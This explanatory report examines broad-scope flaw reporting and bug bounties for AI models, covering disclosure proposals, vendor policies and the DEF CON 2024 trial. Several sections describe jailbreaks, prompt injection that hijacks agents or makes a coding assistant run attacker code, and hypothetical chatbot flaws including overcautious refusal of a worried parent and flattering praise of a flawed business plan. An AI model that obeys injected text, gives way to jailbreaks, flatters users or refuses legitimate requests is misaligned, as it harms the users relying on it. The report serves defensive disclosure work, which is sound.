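# Objections to Broad-Scope Flaw Reporting for AI Models

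## What broad-scope flaw reporting is and who objects to it

For about thirty years, software companies have accepted reports of security holes from outsiders, who tell the company privately, give it time to fix the hole, and then publish what they found. Broad-scope flaw reporting would extend this practice to AI models and widen it to cover any harmful or unintended behavior, including biased answers, dangerous instructions and bad medical advice, as well as security holes. Researchers have made three detailed proposals of this kind since 2024. Objections to them mostly concern how AI models differ from ordinary software, so the objections are hard to judge without some knowledge of the older practice.

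### How a software vulnerability travels from finder to fix

Security people call the practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or CVD. Much of it developed at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that helps people who find vulnerabilities and companies work with each other.

Suppose a researcher notices that an online shop reveals any customer's address to a visitor who changes one number in a web link. She sends the steps that expose the address to the vendor, the company that makes the shop's software. An analyst there repeats the steps to confirm the problem and ranks it against the other problems waiting to be fixed. Engineers write a patch. The vendor and the researcher publish an advisory, and every shop that runs the software installs the patch. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls these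 stages discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

Both sides agree to an embargo, meaning they keep the flaw secret between the report and the advisory. This denies attackers a head start, since a public warning without a remedy can help them more than it helps users. CERT/CC describes the participants as repeatedly asking what they should do about the flaw and who else needs to know. The case closes when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". A software patch usually allows a case to close, but a case about a model behavior that no one can fully remove might never close. One of the main objections starts from this difference.

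CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) sets out the vendor's duties. It is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A vendor should publish a disclosure policy, answer a reporter within a set time, such as two or three business days, and let the reporter check the fix. It should promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, a promise known as safe harbor. It should also assign a CVE identifier, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. CISA and its partners doubt that a long embargo necessarily lowers risk, because attackers may find the vulnerability on their own and every extra participant adds a chance of a leak. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45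 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, with some room for negotiation. The CISA guidance urges vendors to set the widest possible scope for security testing, but that scope does not include biased or harmful answers.

Triage means deciding, before anyone starts on a fix, whether a report is valid, how severe the problem is, and who should handle it. CERT/CC warns that some reports leave out what an analyst needs to reproduce the problem, that others describe things the vendor already knows, and that even valid ones compete for developers' time.

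In a bug bounty program, the vendor also pays outsiders for valid reports, often through a platform company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) put Google's payments at $12 million for a single year. (Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, is a lead author of two of the three proposals.) An organization can commit to accepting reports without committing to pay for them. For example, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal agencies to be able to receive unsolicited reports but does not require them to offer a bounty.

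A coordinator is a third party that passes a report to the organizations concerned and manages the timing. CERT/CC offers this help when several vendors may share a vulnerability, when a vendor does not reply, or when the vendor and reporter disagree about how serious the problem is. In a dispute, it may run its own tests.

### Flaw, vulnerability, jailbreak, incident

Imagine a pharmacy chain with a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and can look up a customer's prescriptions.

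A *flaw* is any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. If a chatbot understates the danger of combining two drugs whenever a customer writes in Portuguese, it has a flaw, even if nobody has attacked it or been harmed yet.

A *security vulnerability* is narrower, because the policy involved is a security policy. The chatbot has such a vulnerability if a customer can type a message that makes it reveal a stranger's prescriptions.

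A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a customer might get a recipe for an illegal drug by asking the chatbot to play a chemist in a novel.

An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred. When a Portuguese-speaking customer follows the chatbot's advice, takes both drugs and ends up in hospital, the flaw has led to an incident.

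*Flaw* is the broadest of these terms. It covers the prescription leak and whatever weakness the novel-writing trick exploits, though security practitioners disagree about whether a jailbreak also counts as a vulnerability. Safety engineers also use the term *hazard* for conditions that may lead to an incident.

### The three proposals

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) addresses a gap in the CVE system, which defines a vulnerability as requiring damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A report that a hiring model disfavors one group of applicants may show no such damage. The paper's framework, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, keeps the CVD sequence but changes what counts as reportable. Each developer would publish an extended model card stating what the system is for (its intent) and its limits, including known problems that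 the developer will not or cannot fix in the next year (its scope). A reportable flaw is unexpected behavior outside that intent and scope. If a developer promises in the card that an image generator's pictures will be free of demographic bias, it has to accept reports of bias. If a developer warns in the card that a bare language model has no protections, it can reject reports of prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions that hijack it.

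A reporter would submit sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and then whether the card covers it. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data the reporter cannot see. Accepted samples go into an automatic test that runs again on later versions, since retraining can bring back an old flaw.

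The obvious weakness is that the vendor writes the model card. Cattell and colleagues note that a company releasing a base model, meant for others to build on, can exclude many reportable flaws by how it describes the model's purpose. To counter this, they propose a "common use" clause that brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the card originally said, but they don't set the threshold. They also arranged a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, with model cards, a submission platform, vendor responses and a panel, although a single event with willing vendors is an easier test than a permanent reporting channel.

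By then, some researchers were already using coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for chatbots. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT output pieces of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days.

In March 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy published a wider call, which two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarized for general readers. Their summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, proposes that outside evaluators fill in a standard AI Flaw Report. The report would name the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, the summary also recommends measuring how often the bad output appears. Developers would replace the bare email address that many of them offer with a reporting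 interface, and extend their bounties from security flaws to safety and trustworthiness flaws. They would also grant evaluators safe harbor, because terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter well-meaning people.

The call's most ambitious element is a new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI flaws roughly what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would receive reports, pass them to data providers, model developers, app makers and government agencies, and release them to the public after a delay. Longpre and Appel argue that AI needs such a center because companies build general-purpose models into products without telling the public, so someone who finds a flaw often cannot know whom to warn.

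Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) turned part of this plan into software in June 2026. FLARE-AI is an open-source web form that accepts reports of all flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers sort the report into one of four types and determine which further questions appear. If the report involves abuse material, the form halts the ordinary submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory, with up to 30 available on the longer path. At the end, the reporter can download the report without submitting it, or send it in one step to chosen developers, coordinators and public databases. The server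 stores nothing by default. Longpre and colleagues accept that more reports will need sorting after submission so that the form turns away fewer real flaws.

### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Before they built the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems. The systems differ most plainly in what they accept.

| Reporting system | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne), Google (AI bounty program), OpenAI (through Bugcrowd), CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities |
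| OpenAI (content report form) | Safety incidents |
| CISA | Security incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | All incidents |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards |
| Mozilla's 0DIN bounty | Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents |
| AI Incident Database, AIAAIC repository, OECD framework | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents |

No model developer's form in the table accepts every kind of flaw. The bodies that do accept every kind keep records or set standards, and they cannot change anyone's model. This split is the survey's best evidence for the proponents' complaint. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers consulted the forms between July 2025 and January 2026 and compared only one or two for each developer. Anthropic, for instance, also runs an invitation-only bounty for model safety.

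Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organizations. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

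Between June and August 2025, FLARE-AI's designers also consulted 49 experts in 32 organizations. Academics formed the largest group, with 14 people. Nine experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Four worked for coordination bodies and three for bounty platforms. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had found earlier. The main disagreement was over length, because people who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted the model, version, access route and much else. FLARE-AI therefore shows extra questions only where they apply. Its designers have not yet measured whether it raises the number of reports or speeds up triage, so its design is based on what experts say they want.

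### The case for breadth, and who makes it

Proponents first argue that many flaws go unreported. Longpre says that people who find a flaw in a model tend to either keep quiet because they do not know where to report it, email a single company, or post on social media before someone else does. He adds that AI systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, some of which probably no one on a company's testing team speaks. The argument seems plausible, and Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. But nobody in this literature has counted the unreported flaws, and the testimony comes largely from people who want a better system.

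Supporters of broad-scope reporting have a stronger argument when they point to *transferable flaws*, which appear in the models of several developers. Longpre and Appel say flaws often transfer between similar systems. The standard example is a universal jailbreak, an input that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Longpre describes one that might work on Meta's Llama models and also on those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the finder tells only Meta, the other three stay exposed. This argument supports coordination between developers more directly than it supports broad scope, because a program limited to jailbreaks would address the problem just as well. To justify broad scope, supporters must also argue that reports of biased or medically wrong answers should reach someone who can act on them.

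Support for broad-scope flaw reporting comes from industry as well as from researchers. Affiliates of Google, Microsoft, HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC, helped write the March 2025 paper, and a Google employee and two people from CERT helped write FLARE-AI. Cohen and Sherrets argue in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the software model of disclosure can carry over to AI, and a co-author at Bugcrowd wants bounties to cover safety, trustworthiness and ethical concerns. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both sell bounty services and would gain from wider bounties. Employees who help write a paper also don't commit their employers to its proposals, and Google's bounty still sends reports of harmful content to a separate channel.

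### The objections

Few of the objections appear in texts written to oppose flaw reporting. Some come from named authors, several of whom support the proposals but acknowledge a difficulty. Others have to be inferred from what reporting programs accept and refuse. According to Longpre and colleagues, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) shows that AI vendors' policies vary widely and that many vendors accept reports of only narrow kinds of security problem.

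A company's decision to exclude harmful outputs from its bounty is weak evidence of its motive. The company may believe that it cannot fix them, want to save its analysts' time, or have another team that handles them.

| Objection | Named or inferred |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot patch a model's behavior as they patch code, so many reports would lead to no fix. | Inferred from program rules that exclude such behavior; Cattell and colleagues grant that a remedy may mean retraining the model. |
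| Reporters and developers share no standard for what makes a report valid. | Named: Cattell and colleagues on the difficulty of judging ethical and safety reports, and Longpre and colleagues on the value judgments in any definition of a flaw. |
| An open door would let in a flood of weak and repetitive reports. | Named: Longpre and colleagues pass on a warning from security researchers about near-duplicates. |
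| Triage of every kind of flaw would cost more than the reports are worth. | Inferred from narrow program scopes; CERT/CC describes the same shortage of time for ordinary vulnerabilities. |
| Prompts and outputs that reproduce a flaw can spread dangerous or illegal material as they pass between organizations. | Named: Longpre and colleagues report this concern from child-safety organizations. |
| Once a jailbreak is public, nothing remains to coordinate. | Inferred from the rules of CVD, in which an embargo protects a secret. |
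| Programs that mix harmful answers with security holes would drain "security vulnerability" of its meaning. | Inferred from programs that accept vulnerabilities only. |

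## The argument that model behavior cannot be fixed like a software bug

The objection from fixability is that reports of harmful model behavior do not belong in a disclosure program, because companies run these programs to get things fixed and such behavior is not a discrete defect that an engineer can patch.

OpenAI has stated both premises in its bounty rules, and Google's rules contain a sentence that sounds like the second. Neither company says that it does not want the reports. That conclusion is an inference from what their bounties exclude.

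### What OpenAI and Google wrote

When OpenAI opened a security bug bounty on the Bugcrowd platform in April 2023, it said that model safety issues fit poorly in a bounty because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that dealing with them often takes substantial research (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI still had that sentence in its rules in November 2025. The same rules exclude jailbreaks, hallucinations (answers that the model makes up), and getting the model to write malicious code, unless the output has a further security effect that OpenAI staff can verify directly.

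The other premise appears in the rules of a second OpenAI bounty, which covers safety issues and opened to the public in 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as wanting to pay for "bug fixes", not "general product improvements".

Google's sentence comes from a program for abuse risks, which are product features that people can use to cause harm. According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability requires a fix, whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Google adds that such features need protections against exploitation at scale. Its example is an app that lets users look up which of their contacts have accounts, which spammers could use to build a huge database. Google would keep the feature and limit the number of lookups. In March 2025 it was offering up to $13,337 for reports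 of abuse risks, so the sentence describes a different kind of remedy and is not a reason to reject reports.

Google did exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations from the program when they affect only the user's own session. The reason in the rules is that its AI products already have a separate channel for content problems. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of the program's first year with generative AI, gives three more reasons:

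- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so its impact on users is hard to assess.
- Staff struggle to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters in a program that pays the first reporter.
- A model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and full mitigation "may be completely infeasible".

Only the last of these is about whether model behavior can be fixed. Google added that jailbreaks do real harm, that it was working on better mitigations, and that it planned to give grants to selected researchers to study them.

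According to the same review, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products that year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. The rate across its whole reward program was similar. This bears on the second premise, because it means the AI problems that Google accepted were about as likely to lead to a change as its ordinary bugs. The figure doesn't show how jailbreak reports would have fared, because Google had excluded them. But most reports to an established software program also lead to no change, and people don't generally treat that as a reason to close the program.

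### What a developer can do with a report

The pharmacy chatbot understates the danger of combining two drugs when a customer writes in Portuguese. A report of this flaw could lead to at least five kinds of response. OpenAI and Google don't state in their program rules how long each takes, so the times here are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Remedy | What it means for the pharmacy | Likely time | What can remain |
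|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | The chain tells the chatbot to refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist | Hours to days | The model may not follow the instruction every time |
| Restrict a tool, meaning a function that the model can operate | The chain stops the chatbot from ordering refills without a pharmacist's approval | Hours to days | The bad advice itself |
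| Add a classifier, a second model that screens questions or answers | The developer trains it to catch reassuring answers about dangerous combinations | Days to weeks | Wordings unlike its training examples; it may also block good answers |
| Retrain the model | The developer adds corrected examples in Portuguese | Weeks to months | Related errors that the examples do not cover |
| Add a test case | The developer puts the reported question to every new version | Hours | The flaw, until another remedy works |

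The second premise is partly right, because a flaw in a language model is harder to fix than a bug in ordinary software. The online shop's web links exposed customers' addresses because the software didn't check who was asking. Once an engineer adds that check, the trick stops working for every customer number. A language model has no single line to correct, because its answer about two drugs comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. If a developer trains the model on corrected answers about this pair of drugs, it may still get another pair wrong, or the same pair under their brand names, or the same question in Galician. The developer cannot test every wording, and retraining can also worsen answers that were fine before.

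So a report about model behavior will often make the behavior rarer without ending it. That still helps the pharmacy's customers a good deal. If nine in ten of those who would have received the dangerous answer now receive a safe one, the report was useful, even though the case remains open.

Whether a flaw can be fixed also depends on who receives the report. The pharmacy chain can edit its system prompt but cannot retrain a model that it rents from another company. The model's developer may be able to fix a flaw that the chain cannot. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the University of Edinburgh study of vendors' policies, recommends that companies in the chain's position either forward such reports to the developer or tell the public whose model they use.

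Piao, Li and Woods, who wrote the study, also doubt that software is as different as the objection assumes. Researchers have long held that modern computers are too complex to be perfectly secure, and the late security engineer Ross Anderson described the software industry's approach as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". Companies still accept vulnerability reports. The comparison is fair up to a point, but developers can fully fix an individual software bug even if the product will never be secure, and they may not be able to do the same for an individual flaw in a model.

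### How 264 vendors draw the line

If developers exclude harmful behavior because they cannot fix it, we would expect their policies to accept only reports of flaws they can fix, and sometimes to give this as the reason for excluding others. The Edinburgh study is the best source for checking this.

Piao, Li and Woods took 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites post security contacts, and through web searches. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment, and 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact.

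Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI problems explicitly. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The team then counted how often each type of problem appeared as in scope or out of scope.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
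| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small and omit policies that do not mention a given problem, but they fit the fixability argument badly. Developers have no complete remedy for prompt injection or jailbreaks, for much the same reason. The model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, and an attacker can always try new words. Yet ten policies accept prompt injection and four exclude it, while more policies exclude jailbreaks than accept them. The two problems differ mostly in who is harmed. Prompt injection can let an attacker make someone else's assistant act against that person, whereas a jailbreak usually gives the person typing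 something that the developer did not want to provide. Model extraction is also hard to rule out while customers can query a model, and nearly every policy that mentions it accepts it. Piao, Li and Woods suggest that vendors accept it because their own intellectual property is at stake.

The reasons vendors give also suggest that unfixability is not their main motive for excluding problems. Eight excluded a problem because reporters could not demonstrate an impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned trouble reproducing the behavior, and four accepted a low risk. Only two, including OpenAI, wrote that they could not patch the problem. These counts somewhat understate the argument's influence, because many vendors list exclusions without giving a reason, and "expected behavior" can mean behavior that a company has given up on removing. But if unfixability were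 the main motive across the industry, more than two of these companies would probably have mentioned it.

The study sorts vendors into three postures and classifies 46 vendors as proactive because they tell researchers how to report AI problems. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and support them with guides, examples or separate severity ratings. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or problems to an ordinary security policy. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.

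Another 115 vendors do not mention AI in their policies, but this does not necessarily mean they refuse to fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor's policy does not mention them, for example, but the company has patched one in its coding assistant through which injected text could make it run an attacker's code.

The last group is the 103 restrictive vendors. Of these, 96 have no channel for reports of any kind, even about an ordinary password leak. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, and one of them, the bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary.

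Piao, Li and Woods then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record built largely from press reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. Papers at four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024 had a similar emphasis to the policies, with more than half about technical attacks on models. Vendors also tended to act late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection.

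The researchers acknowledge that both comparisons are skewed. Journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot that insults people than a leak that a company quietly repairs, and security conferences attract security papers. Even so, the mismatch counts against the view that existing scopes reflect where harm occurs. Piao, Li and Woods recommend that vendors at least track content problems through dedicated safety channels and let outside researchers study the data, but they do not argue that vendors should include these problems in their bounties.

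The study covers policy changes only up to August 2025. Google opened a separate bounty for AI products that October, and OpenAI followed in March 2026 with a new safety program that tests the fixability argument more directly.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) said the program is for issues that pose real risks but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers cases where outside text can hijack an agent (an AI product that acts on a user's behalf) or where an agent takes other harmful actions. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Other issues may earn a reward, case by case, if the reporter identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

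In its security rules, OpenAI treated model safety issues as different from discrete, fixable bugs. In its new program, it asks whether each flaw has a discrete remedy. That is a considerable concession, because it means some safety issues have one. The hijacked agent is the clearest case. OpenAI may be unable to guarantee that a model never obeys a malicious web page, but it can make the agent ask for confirmation before it sends an email.

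OpenAI's public bug bounty still excludes general jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company's explanation that disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Yet OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in private campaigns. The post describes one that offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biological safety set. Applicants needed relevant experience and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has a similar program with rewards of up to $35,000, which it uses to test the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations.

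These campaigns count against the claim that jailbreak reports are useless because nobody can patch a jailbreak. The companies want the reports because they can use them to improve a particular defense. The narrow task helps, since a fixed set of questions gives a clear pass or fail, and a jailbreak that works on all of them probably exposes a general weakness in the classifier. A trick that makes a chatbot swear provides neither a clear test nor evidence of a general weakness. The evidence therefore supports paying for severe, general jailbreaks, but gives little support for paying for every jailbreak.

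According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible issues if they include a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations. Asking researchers to propose remedies saves OpenAI's engineers some work, but outsiders cannot see the training data, classifiers or server logs, and may not know whether a behavior has a simple cause.

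Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes a case of this sort from OpenAI's bug bounty on Bugcrowd. During ordinary use, ChatGPT gave him output that appeared to include someone else's medical information. A reviewer closed his first report as not reproducible. OpenAI reopened it because an internal review had confirmed an underlying technical issue that arose "only in narrow conditions". The company fixed the issue and paid him $2,000. It acknowledged that he had seen unexpected output but did not confirm that the information was real or belonged to another user.

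This is one researcher's own account, and he admits that his theories about the cause are guesses, but the sequence of events matters more here. From the outside, the output could have been a hallucination, which OpenAI's security rules exclude, and nobody could have known that it had a fixable cause until someone with internal access investigated. Under a rule that admits only fixable flaws, a report like this would have to be judged fixable before that investigation began.

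It is unclear how much the safety program has achieved. According to the forum post, the program had rewarded six reports, and the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The poster thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, though strict rules or a lack of publicity would produce the same numbers.

### Refusing a report and declining to pay for it

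OpenAI's 2023 argument was about bounties. The same notice excludes model safety issues from the bounty program but asks people to report them through a model-behavior form so that OpenAI's researchers can use the reports to improve the model. OpenAI also extends safe harbor to research on these issues and may in rare cases reward academic work on them. Google likewise separates bounties from reporting. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward program is not "the right format" for content problems, but Google still encourages people to report them.

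The difficulty of fixing model behavior is a decent reason not to pay bounties for reports of it. To pay bounties, a company has to be able to count separate flaws. OpenAI credits the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration, and Google also rewards whoever reports first. If a behavior has endless variants, one person could rephrase the same jailbreak fifty times and ask for fifty payments, and the company would have no obvious way to decide which were new. Companies also pay bounties for help with engineering. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that a reliable demonstration helps engineers by isolating the bug. An example of a broad tendency in a model does much less to isolate the problem.

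The difficulty of patching a model is not a reason to refuse a report. A developer can use an example it cannot patch to measure how common a behavior is, to choose what goes into the next round of training, or to warn businesses that have built on the model. If the danger is grave enough, the developer can delay a release. Google evidently expects to use reports in some of these ways. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that the feedback function inside Google's products records the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose a behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". This training is a remedy, though a slow one, and the need for those details is a sensible reason to have a separate reporting channel.

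Reporters get less from the separate channel. In its bounty rules, OpenAI promises a prompt first response, timely fixes for validated vulnerabilities, and credit. For the model-behavior form, it promises safe harbor and says its researchers can use the reports. Piao, Li and Woods note that none of the eight vendors with a back channel pays for reports sent there, and they call for research into which department reads them.

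The objection counts against the part of the March 2025 call that would extend bounties to safety and trustworthiness flaws, at least where a flaw has no clear boundary. It has little bearing on the request for a proper way to submit reports and have someone assess them. Under Cattell and colleagues' framework, flaws that cannot be fixed can be included among the limits that a developer states in its model card.

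Evidence that reports of model behavior rarely change anything would strengthen the objection. Google has published the share of its AI bug reports that led to mitigations, but its announcements include no such figure for the feedback function, and OpenAI's program pages include none for the model-behavior form. Until a developer counts how many of those reports lead to changes, its claim that they help improve the model is as hard to check as the objector's claim that they cannot.

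## The argument that there is no agreed standard for a valid report

Before a developer can count the reports that lead to changes, someone has to decide which reports describe a real flaw. For a security hole this is usually easy, since nearly everyone agrees that an online shop shouldn't reveal one customer's address to another. The objection is that most model behavior has no standard of this kind:

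1. A reviewer can judge a report only against some statement of what the system should do.
2. For most model behavior, either nobody has written such a statement or people disagree about what it should be.
3. So a program that accepts every kind of flaw would have its reviewers ruling on contested values, one report at a time.

Supporters of flaw reporting accept much of this argument. Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", and that others may dispute the view of risk behind FLARE-AI's categories. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report alleging bias may itself be biased, for instance because the reporter picked the worst examples. Neither group concludes that developers should turn such reports away, and that conclusion is an inference about why some programs stay narrow.

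The definition of a flaw makes it harder to agree on a standard because it covers violations of implied as well as stated policies. A developer that never wrote a rule against flattery may still have one in mind, but the reporter and the reviewer each have to guess what it is.

### Three disputed reports

A mother asks a pharmacy chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous for a toddler. The chatbot refuses and suggests that she see a doctor. She reports the refusal as overcautious, because her son may just have swallowed some. Another customer thinks the chatbot was right, because the next person to ask might want to hurt a child. Both describe the output accurately, but they disagree about whether it is worse to refuse a worried parent or to help someone dangerous when the chatbot can't tell who is asking.

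McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *To Err is AI*, which covers a trial where they judged reports themselves. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on the user's intent, and a refusal could be wrong if the user's purpose was innocent. Culture and law mattered too, since some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one place and celebrated in another.

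Suppose a voter asks a chatbot to summarize the debate over rent control and gets four strong arguments on one side and two weak ones on the other. To call this a flaw, a reviewer needs a view of what neutrality requires. Neutrality could mean equal space for each side or space in proportion to expert opinion, and these standards could lead to opposite verdicts. Cattell and colleagues add that a developer's own policies can conflict. If a developer promises both to treat political groups alike and to block abuse, and one group's supporters are abusive far more often, it may be unable to keep both promises fully.

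A user shows a chatbot a business plan that leaves out the rent, and the chatbot flatters the user by calling the plan brilliant. One such chat is minor, since people often praise their friends' bad plans. But if a million people ask about such plans and the chatbot wrongly praises one in twenty, 50,000 people get bad encouragement, and some of them may sign a lease. Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum from errors a developer cannot accept even once to errors that matter only when a huge number of cases show the same pattern. Academics who advised on FLARE-AI likewise wanted severity ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society.

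The dispute over flattery is partly about measurement. Most people would agree that the chatbot should have mentioned the rent, and data could show how often it makes this kind of mistake. More data would do much less to settle the argument about the painkiller.

### Writing the standard down first

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the framework from Cattell and colleagues, addresses this objection by having the developer state the system's intent and scope in a model card before any report arrives. Reviewers then compare the report with the card, so they don't have to decide how an ideal model would behave. The same behavior can be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another, whereas the CVE system applies one definition of a vulnerability to all software.

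Cattell and colleagues want developers to express intent in measurements where they can. One of their examples is an image generator that shows people in particular careers at rates matching United States demographics. They also want the card to cover the complete system, because a filter may block hate speech that the language model can produce.

Here is how a developer might handle the three disputed reports, with invented wording for the card:

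| Report | Possible statement in the card | Evidence of a departure | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot gives standard poisoning advice to anyone who asks | Refusals across many wordings of the question | Whether this is the right policy |
| Slanted answer | Summaries of policy debates give each main side equal space | Lopsided summaries across a fair sample of topics | Which sides are "main", and whether equal space is fair |
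| Flattery | The chatbot points out serious errors in at least 95% of plans | A lower rate on a representative set of plans | Which errors are serious, and whether 95% is enough |

The last column shows that a model card moves the main choice from the reviewer to the developer, who makes it once, in public, for every reporter. The dispute over values remains, but this is a considerable improvement because a critic who thinks the policy on painkillers is wrong can say so openly, without having to present it as a malfunction.

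The framework's independent appeals panel matters most when the developer claims that the reporter's samples are unrepresentative, since the panel can check this claim against data that outsiders cannot see. The panel also has some discretion. If a developer promises that its hiring model will be demographically balanced, and the model misses by a small margin that is normal in the industry, the panel may decline to recognize the flaw, even though the model strictly falls short of what was promised.

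Sven Cattell, the framework's lead author, wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper did not discuss the process's drawbacks, mostly because the process was untested. AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker conference, tested the process there in August 2024.

### The 2024 trial at DEF CON

The trial, Generative Red Team 2, took place over two days in Las Vegas. Its 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, acted as the vendor. They asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. AI Village had explained beforehand, in *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*,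 that a report would earn a bounty if it led to a change in the documentation.

#### How the judges weighed evidence

Many promises in the card were statistical. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a promise to refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer wouldn't break that promise. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a person will need about 100 tries on average to find a failure, so finding one is easy and proves little.

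Most participants were used to security work, where one working attack is enough, and many submitted single prompts. After the first day, the judges changed the rules. They raised the main bounty, for evidence that the card needed to change, tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. They then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. After that, they stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 bounty.

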